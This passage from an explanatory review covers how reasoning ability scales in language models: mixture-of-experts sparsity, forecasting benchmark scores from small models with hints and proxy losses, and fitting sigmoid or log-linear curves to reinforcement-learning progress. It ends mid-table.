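Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* by adding experts while keeping the active parameters and the 125 billion training tokens fixed. Their models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and used 2 to 16 for each token. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising with total parameters. On GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus, the models with more active parameters improved and then got worse as total parameters grew, even though pretraining loss kept improving.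 The best mathematics results came at about 20 tokens per total parameter, which is roughly 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token did better.

The same pattern appeared in two programming tests. On GSM8K, it remained after reinforcement learning and when each model's final answer was the most common of its 128 answers to a problem. Removing training data derived from GSM8K didn't change the pattern in the pretrained models either.

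Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with more experts, each one is trained on too little text to learn to reason well. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. Overfitting could have worsened Nakamura's programming results, because the models were trained on the same code four times.

More training text improves reasoning only if it is the right kind. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, but its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%. Mathematics made up about a quarter of the smaller training set and only about 7% of the larger one, so the larger set had eight times as much text but only about twice as much mathematics.

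Other studies disagree about how general the penalty is. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared models at equal pretraining loss. Those that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse on reading comprehension, but not on commonsense or world knowledge. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, perhaps because writing out the steps made up for the lower compute per token.

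Inactive parameters can also help reasoning if some of them form a lookup table instead of experts. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced some experts with a table that stores information about short sequences of tokens, such as names and common phrases, while keeping the numbers of total and active parameters the same. Loss was lowest when the table held 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, but also by 2.2 on GSM8K, 2.4 on MATH and 5.0 on BBH. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that, with the table, the early layers don't have to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more layers free for reasoning.

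### Choosing a size for reasoning

A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how well it reasons unless one also knows how many parameters are active, what they do and how much relevant text the model has seen. Average loss can also mislead developers. In Nakamura's experiments, adding experts kept lowering the loss even after the GSM8K score had started to fall, so a developer guided by loss alone would have kept adding them.

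For a dense model, choosing a slightly wrong size raises the loss very little, because an isoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. In the invented example above, a model 30% larger than the best size would have a loss only about 0.01 higher. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the effect on accuracy could be more noticeable where the S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy is steep. With the invented sigmoid from the first section, the same error would lower accuracy by up to about two points.

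## How can small models that score near zero forecast a large one?

Small models that score near zero can help forecast a large model's score, but only if developers measure more than the number of correct answers. Almost any curve fits a row of scores near zero. The small models still differ in the probability they assign to a correct solution and in their accuracy when given part of the solution as a hint. On the Delphi ladder, hints have worked best. Researchers used runs of at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of the 10^23-FLOP model to within three percentage points, while a curve fitted to the plain scores missed by 13 points.

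Suppose two models trained with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs take a test of 250 problems. The first solves one and the second solves two. A sigmoid from 0% to 100% that passes through both scores predicts about 6% for a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs. If the second model had happened to solve four problems, the sigmoid would predict 52%.

Real forecasts go wrong in the same way. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Krajewski and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out runs that scored close to chance, but a developer whose small models all score at chance can't do that.

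### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI attempted an early forecast of this kind before it finished training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a prediction of the model's results on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The engineers estimated each problem's pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, and fitted a power law:

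average of −log(pass rate) = a / C^k

C is compute, and a and k are fitted constants. OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate separately. Zero has no finite logarithm, so the formula works only for problems that even the smallest models sometimes solve. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form for the overall score.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast. It also didn't test the harder case, in which the small models never succeed.

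### Delphi and other developers' models

The Delphi ladder offers a more open test. Will Held and other Marin developers published its scaling law and models in May 2026. Their loss forecast for the largest run was within 0.2%, but even loss is hard to extrapolate this far without a careful fit. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts of loss on Paloma, a varied collection of texts, for seven larger Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, was off by 0.149.

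The approach has also worked for a different architecture. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, also trained with 10^23 FLOPs, reached a loss within 1% of what its developers had predicted.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes how the team forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps. For tests where the model writes its own answer, the first step predicts bits per byte from compute. Bits per byte is the task loss from the first section, measured on a reference solution with base-2 logarithms. The second step uses a sigmoid to convert the first step's prediction into a benchmark score. Most of the Delphi models score near chance, so the team fitted the sigmoid to models from outside the ladder, including Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, and OLMo 2.

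Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this procedure for GSM8K. When they used only the smaller Delphi models for both steps, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The first step could extend a trend, but the second still fitted a sigmoid to scores near zero.

Adding eleven stronger outside models fixed the sigmoid, but the forecast could still be wrong. When the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the first step predicted task loss inaccurately. This greatly affected the accuracy forecast because the largest model lies close to the steepest part of the sigmoid. At the steepest point of the invented sigmoid from the first section, an error of 0.05 in task loss would change predicted accuracy by about nine points.

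This method also requires stronger models that already exist. A company training the most capable model yet won't find any that reach the scores it wants to predict. Outside models with the same bits per byte may also have different accuracies because they learned from different text.

### More attempts or more training

Another approach is to sample a weak model's answers to each problem until one is correct. This can measure pass rates far too low to show up on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these rates to predict the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model almost exactly.

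A model with pass rate p on a problem needs 1/p attempts on average to solve it, so the number of attempts rises quickly as the model gets weaker. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right only 20% of the time, it needs about 10 million attempts.

Lucky guesses also matter at such low rates. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. Its pass rate would be measurable but would not reflect mathematical ability. A programming problem with thorough tests is much harder to pass by luck.

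Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead gave small models extra training on the task. With this fine-tuning, scores begin to rise at a smaller model size, and more fine-tuning data lowers that size further. The researchers fitted a law to how that size changes with the amount of data, then used it to estimate where scores would begin to rise without fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would score above chance.

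A fourfold extrapolation is short compared with Delphi's 300-fold one. The method also needs a supply of training problems similar to those in the test, and a separate fine-tuning run for each combination of model and amount of data.

### Testing a model on someone else's solution

Measuring probabilities takes much less compute than sampling, because the model only has to process an existing solution instead of generating one. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called rBridge. The goal was to find out whether a model with one billion parameters could indicate how models with 13 and 32 billion would perform.

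The smallest model's accuracy did not help forecast the larger models' performance. The researchers trained the models on the same text and tested them every 250 billion tokens, up to 3.75 trillion. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the larger models improved steadily, while the smallest model's accuracy fluctuated and trended downwards. Its loss on a correct solution fell smoothly over the same period.

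The choice of solution matters, however. Some benchmarks have answers written in a style that is rare in pretraining text, and a small model's loss on them can be as noisy as its accuracy. Koh and colleagues replaced these answers with a much stronger model's reasoning, leaving out phrases such as "Final Answer:". This lowered the small model's average loss across five benchmarks by about 75%, which suggests that the reasoning was closer to the small model's pretraining text.

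rBridge then gives more weight to the tokens that matter for solving the problem. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a strong model that has just written "8 × 12 =" is almost certain that 96 comes next. It is much less certain whether to start the following sentence with "So", "Then" or "Now". The method uses this difference as a weight:

weighted loss on a token = −log(small model's probability) × strong model's confidence

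The researchers rescale the strong model's confidence to run from 0 to 1. Because the two models may divide text into different tokens, they also average it over the letters in each of the small model's tokens. Failing to predict 96 therefore counts almost fully, but failing to predict "So" counts little.

Koh and colleagues fitted curves to predict larger models' scores on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and HumanEval, from the one-billion-parameter model's weighted loss. The larger models were the 13-billion-parameter model, a fine-tuned version of it, and the 32-billion-parameter model. The curves explained 83% to 87% of the variation in the scores used to fit them. On points left out of the fit, they were off by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Accuracy was a worse predictor, even when measured on models 7 or 13 times larger than the small one. A version of Snell's fine-tuning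 method also did poorly, though Koh and colleagues used it to follow progress during training rather than to predict when scores would begin to rise.

These errors are small partly because the task is easier than predicting a new model's score. Each point on the curve pairs the small and large models after the same number of training tokens, so the fit already includes scores from the large model. Both models also improve as training continues, so any measure that changes steadily with the number of tokens would follow the large model's score to some extent, even if it had little to do with reasoning.

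In a stricter test, Koh and colleagues fitted a curve relating the results of models with one and seven billion parameters on one collection of training text, then applied it to a second collection without refitting. The errors were low. A developer could therefore test new training text on the small model alone, at a seventh of the compute. The researchers tried only one alternative collection, because training the two models on a trillion tokens each took thousands of hours on H100 processors.

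*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but doesn't need the strong model's probabilities, so the solutions can come from human experts or from commercial models that return only text.

At each token of a solution, the researchers record ten measures of how the tested model's prediction compares with the expert's choice. These include whether the expert's token was the model's top prediction and how uncertain the model was. The researchers then average each measure in eight ways, such as by giving more weight to rare tokens, which yields 80 numbers from one pass of the model over the solution.

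These measures followed smooth power laws as training went on. When the researchers used them to forecast benchmark accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, the errors were about half as large as when they used loss or compute. Researchers can't fit the final step from these measures to a score until a model has some measurable accuracy, a difficulty the Delphi team also met.

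### Three kinds of hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the measure and make the test easier. They give each model a hint and vary its strength, called the hint level H. At H = 0, the test is unchanged. The researchers tried three kinds:

| Hint | What the model gets | What raising H does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The beginning of a worked solution | Shows more of the solution |
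| Masking | A worked solution with random words hidden | Hides fewer words |
| Logit mixing | Help from a stronger model in choosing each token | Gives the stronger model more influence |

The solutions used for truncation and masking leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it. With truncation at H = 0.5, a model might see that Beth has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies and then have to work out the rest itself. With masking at the same level, it would see about half the words from every part of the solution, including the last step.

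Logit mixing works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The stronger model, called the teacher, has the worked solution in its prompt. The formula adds the two models' logits:

combined logit = tested model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Adding logits effectively multiplies probabilities. Suppose the choice is between 96 and 20, and a small model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%. A teacher model given the solution assigns them 99% and 1%. The combined probability of 96 is about 52% at H = 0.5 and about 92% at H = 1. Each chosen token becomes part of both models' input, so the teacher can also help the small model recover after a mistake.

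The researchers tested these hints on base models from the Delphi ladder, using 256 GSM8K problems. These models had 447 million to 25 billion parameters and spanned twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) on 60 AIME problems and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level for every model, including those that scored near zero without a hint. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level. Masked hints helped steadily more as more words became visible, while truncated hints made little difference until they showed most of the solution.

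### A joint formula for compute and hints

The forecast depends on an exchange rate between hints and compute. If a certain hint raises a small model's score as much as a hundred times the compute would, scores with hints carry information about scores at larger scales. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

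C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or, for the post-trained families, of the number of parameters. The sigmoid runs from a lower limit B to an upper limit A, and F is a floor below which accuracy can't fall. β₁ and β₂ set how strongly compute and hints raise the score, and β₃ sets where the rise happens. Raising H by one unit has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁).

As an invented example, suppose that F is 2%, B is 0%, A is 100%, β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 9 and β₃ is −35.5. The formula then gives these accuracies:

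| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 2% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 2% | 4% | 27% | 78% |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 27% | 78% | 97% | almost 100% |

A developer with only the first two models would learn nothing from the first column, but the scores at H = 0.5 show the effect of increasing compute from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOPs. The differences along each row show the effect of hints. Together, these comparisons determine all three β constants, and setting C to 23 and H to 0 gives a forecast of 27% for the large model. In this example, a hint of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as multiplying compute by a thousand.

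The calculation assumes a constant exchange rate, but the rate is only roughly constant on real models. A formula fitted jointly to all models and hint levels missed the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Fitting separate curves for each model and each hint level reduced the error to 1.8 points for masking and 1.6 for truncation, but used between 42 and 102 constants instead of six. On Delphi, the joint formula for masking and truncation fitted worst at the lowest accuracies, which is a drawback for forecasting because much of the smallest models' range lies there.

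### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast with logit mixing, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, came within three points of that score. A plain sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. A plain sigmoid fitted to only the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high.

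Repeating the logit-mixing forecast with nine sets of small models gave an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, occurred when the biggest model in the fit had used 0.03% of the target's compute. The forecast stabilized once the fit included models with about 0.2% of the target's compute.

This accuracy required several training runs at each budget. The original ladder had only one run for most budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained 20 more, so that every budget below 10^23 FLOPs had three runs with different random seeds, and averaged each budget's scores. With only the original seeds, the average forecasting error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Extra small runs use little compute compared with the final one, but a developer who trains one model per size would lose most of the method's accuracy.

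Truncation and masking, which don't need a teacher, worked less well on Delphi. The weaker models couldn't make much use of written solutions. No model below 10^22 FLOPs scored more than 12% with truncation, even when given the whole solution except the answer. When forecasts extended beyond about ten times the compute, they were too low with masking and too high with truncation. Averaging the two worked well, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

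For the post-trained families, the researchers used this average of masking and truncation. In the Qwen2.5 case where the plain sigmoid had predicted nearly 100%, the hinted forecast missed by 3.0 points. Including Delphi, they made 19 comparisons with different families and numbers of small models, and the hinted forecast was closer to the largest model's score in 17. The median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

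The 19 comparisons exclude cases in which every model in a family scored zero without a hint, or every model scored above zero. The post-trained families weren't designed as scaling ladders, and their developers may have changed the training recipe from one size to the next. Delphi is the only one of the five families trained with a single recipe, so the strongest evidence comes from one ladder and one benchmark. The researchers made their forecast after Delphi's largest model already existed, whereas the Delphi team registered its loss forecast in advance.

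### What makes a hint useful

Some ways of making a test easier add no information. Suppose that a tester gives a model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets it try the problem alone. If its ordinary accuracy is a, its new accuracy is:

H + (1 − H)a

If the hinted score depends only on H and the ordinary score, two models that both score zero will have the same accuracy at every hint level, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such a hint cannot improve any forecast, because the hinted scores can be calculated from the ordinary ones. A useful hint has to reveal differences between models with the same ordinary score, for example by testing whether they can finish a calculation that someone else has started.

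Repeated attempts partly meet this condition. The researchers treated each doubling of attempts as one more unit of H and fitted the same formula to pass@k scores. The forecasts were generally better than those from a plain sigmoid but worse than those from the written hints.

Hints require a correct solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions written by people, but AIME and Humanity's Last Exam needed new ones. The researchers sampled them from strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and kept only those that reached the right answer. They collected ten per problem, then had another model remove the final answer from each. On Humanity's Last Exam, they could use only questions that one of these models had solved. The method therefore can't yet forecast performance on problems that neither people nor models have solved.

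Logit mixing also needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the tested models. Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could be the teacher. The researchers put the worked solution in the teacher's prompt as though the teacher had written it, then asked it to solve the problem another way. The testing was extensive, with 29 hint levels and 32 answers per problem, or roughly 240,000 short answers from each model.

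Finding a teacher was harder for the post-trained families. The researchers used the second-largest model in each family, which tended to write unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models' predictions were less confident, so the same value of H gave the teacher more influence. When the tested model and the teacher preferred different tokens at H = 1, the teacher's token came out ahead 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the tested model's mostly restored the right order and cut the error on the largest model from 6.4 points to 4.8.

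### Ranking recipes instead of predicting scores

Choosing between two training recipes takes less information than predicting a score. If a measurement is 20 points too low for both recipes, a developer can still use it to pick the better one, but not to predict whether the finished model will solve 10% or 40% of the problems.

Koh and colleagues tested the easier task, predicting which of two collections of training text would produce the better model with 1.2 billion parameters. They based the predictions on models with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters, trained on each of 25 collections. rBridge was right for 80.8% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

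The target tests were ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, both multiple choice. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 because even the 1.2-billion-parameter models' scores on it were too noisy. The result is therefore only weak evidence that tiny models can identify the best training text for written mathematics.

Patel and colleagues ranked the same number of collections with even less compute. Their rankings were as accurate as those based on ordinary benchmark scores but took about 10,000 times less compute. They also ranked 18 finished models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on AIME and five other difficult benchmarks. They used the models' scores on four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine their 80 measures, then predicted the models' order on the other two.

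The predicted and actual orders had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge. rBridge had done much better when the models shared a training recipe. Models from different families also differ in architecture and post-training, so a lower loss on a solution from another source may reflect a familiar writing style as much as better reasoning.

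Hints can also help rank models. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven weak models whose AIME scores ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%. They needed 4,096 attempts at every problem to establish the true order. One attempt per problem with a truncation hint recovered that order about as well as five attempts without one. The hint put three or four more of the 21 pairs of models in the right order than a single attempt without a hint did.

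They did the same with seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, where one attempt with a hint was worth about six attempts without one. The models' ranking by average score there was almost unrelated to their ranking by the number of problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts, so a developer would have to decide which measure matters before trying to predict it.

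## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning follow a predictable curve?

Scores during reinforcement learning often follow a smooth curve that researchers can extend to about twice the compute if the training recipe is stable and the test problems resemble the training problems. In one test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run closely matched the next 50,000. Forecasts for other kinds of problems are less reliable. Researchers also have difficulty predicting early in a run where the score will stop rising.

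### How the training works

Developers start with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version in which a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0.

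A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### A sigmoid fitted to half a run

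Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments with this kind of training. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors used to train AI models. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held out 1,000 of these problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They fitted this sigmoid to the average share of correct attempts:

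R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose two recipes start from the same model, which scores 30%, and B is 2 for both. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (4,000/8,000)² is 0.25, so the first recipe has made 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its 30-point gain and scores 54%.

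| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 36% |
| 8,000 | 54% | 46% |
| 16,000 | 58% | 59% |
| 32,000 | 60% | 66% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 8,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this. When they raised the model's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, C_mid rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, but the fitted ceiling also rose, from 61% to 64.5%.

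Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is another constant. The two formulas are almost the same when C is much larger than C_mid. At low compute, however, the power law falls without limit, so researchers have to discard the early measurements. This is a problem because reinforcement learning runs produce few measurements, and even the longest run here had only about 75.

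On that run, a power law fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the ceiling dropped to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the measured score leveled off near 65%.

The researchers continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores stayed close to the sigmoid they had fitted to the first half. This test was easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted constants, the model had made about 93% of its total gain by the halfway mark and had only about 5% left to make in the second half. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, where the researchers fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000. Scout's fitted ceiling was 71%, and it surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of the compute.

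Only stable recipes can be extended this far. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more solutions were cut off at the length limit.

### What moves the ceiling

Some changes to the recipe raised the fitted ceiling, most clearly an increase in numerical precision. One program generates the solutions and another updates the parameters, and rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so the differences disrupt training. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three repeated runs of another recipe suggested a margin of error of about two points, so this gain is too large to be chance. Replacing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised the ceiling considerably.

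Other changes mainly affected how quickly the model improved. In one standard setup, the processors that generate solutions finish a whole batch before they receive new parameters. Sending them the new parameters immediately left the performance ceiling about the same, but the model approached it much faster.

The two kinds of change are harder to separate than these results suggest. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they undid those choices one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about two points of each other. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped Scout. Other parts of the recipe can apparently compensate for a missing one, so a change that adds nine points to one recipe may add nothing to another.

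All these curves show scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems but held out of training. Performance on the AIME competition also improved steadily. With small batches (fewer solutions per update), however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the held-out score would have been misleading about those benchmarks.

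### Two laws that fit equally well

Other developers describe the same kind of progress with a straight line. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps. In a log-linear law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref)

Here b sets the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score.

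Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this law with the sigmoid in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws fit the first 200 steps almost equally well. On each of five benchmarks, the shares of variation they explained differed by less than four percentage points.

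Beyond that range, they diverge quickly. The table uses the constants Cheng and colleagues fitted to the AIME 2024 scores of the model trained on both mathematics and code. The fitting data end at around 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |
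| 400,000 | 47% | 89% |

If the sigmoid is right, the developer should stop training soon, but if the line is right, ten times the compute would add another 22 points. The line must fail by about 1.3 million GPU-hours, where it passes 100%, but it could fail at any point before then.

The laws agree at first because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. A straight stretch gives only a height and a slope, which are not enough to determine the sigmoid's three unknown constants. Suppose a model has gone from 30% to 45% and is gaining 7.5 points each time the logarithm of compute rises by one. A ceiling of 60% with B = 1 fits this exactly, and so does a ceiling of 90% with B = 0.67. The developer can tell which ceiling is right only once the curve starts to bend.

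Over the extra 150 steps, neither law was clearly better. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line. The one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the line overestimated its scores. Forecasts for the mathematics benchmarks stayed fairly accurate under both kinds of training, while those for coding and planning were less stable. The average over the five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual curves.

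The fitted ceilings need particular caution. For the model trained on both subjects, the same scores from the same run gave a ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they counted training steps. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 100% and C_mid was more than a million GPU-hours, which just means the curve hadn't started to bend.

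Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas work. The theory treats training as shifting probability towards strategies that lead to correct answers, and they prove that either formula approximates the resulting curve over a limited range. The proof assumes a single training problem and a language model that has stopped getting better at carrying out each strategy. It explains why the curves look regular over that range, but doesn't justify extrapolating them to ten times the compute.

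### Larger models learn faster

A developer may also want to forecast how a larger model will respond to the same training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong, L, falls as a power law in compute:

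log L = E(N) − k(N) log C, where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets where the curve starts and k(N) sets how fast the errors fall. Larger models have a higher k, but it can't exceed K_max, and it reaches half of that at N₀ parameters. For the base models of up to 32 billion parameters, K_max was 0.152 and N₀ was 17.4 billion. With those constants, ten times the compute removes about 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for 32 billion and 25% for 72 billion, and it would never remove more than 30% for any model. The rate predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched the rate Tan and colleagues measured.

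Under the formula, errors keep shrinking towards zero, but so slowly that halving the largest model's errors would take nearly 300 times the compute. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an S-shaped alternative with a lower limit on errors, which also fitted the data well. Their experiments therefore don't settle whether there is a ceiling on performance.

Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same formula, but their K_max was only about half that of comparable Qwen models. Tan and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve to the training process rather than to the particular model. Even if they are right, the rate clearly depends on the starting model. The gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on code and science hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

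The compute needed for training also depends on the problems. In experiments with logic problems, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that training compute follows a power law in the depth of reasoning required. Doubling the depth took about twice the compute in the simplest kind of logic and about six times as much in the most expressive. This is much slower than exponential growth, in which each extra step of reasoning would multiply the compute by a fixed factor.

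### How pretraining sets the returns

Few researchers have the resources to repeat both pretraining and reinforcement learning many times. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this practical by using chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The main analysis covered 36 combinations of model size, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and amount of pretraining.

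Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, the absolute rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs and 0.99 at 10^20, with lower loss meaning a higher score. Loss predicted scores before reinforcement learning less well, so a base model's score after this training may be easier to forecast than its current score, at least in chess.

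Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Model size had a smaller effect. Using these relationships, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

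Predicting the scores of one of the three smaller model sizes from all the other sizes gave a typical error of under two points. For the largest size, the typical error was 4.8 points, which is more relevant to a developer who wants to forecast a bigger model.

Most of the runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to them. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to fit a sigmoid. The fitted ceilings for these ten models ranged from 12% to 47%, although the models differed only in how much pretraining they had received. Pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in the ceilings.

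A smaller experiment with language gave similar results. The researchers trained 14 versions of a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The versions had been pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and those with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster.

Allen-Zhu reached a compatible conclusion from the experiments on two-hop questions. Fine-tuning couldn't add the missing skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining, so he recommends including reasoning examples in the pretraining text from early on.

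### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the ceiling A can't be higher than the share of problems that the model could already solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing pass@1, the score for a single attempt, with pass@k for a large k. These are the results of Cheng and colleagues for the Qwen model before and after training on mathematics alone:

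| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
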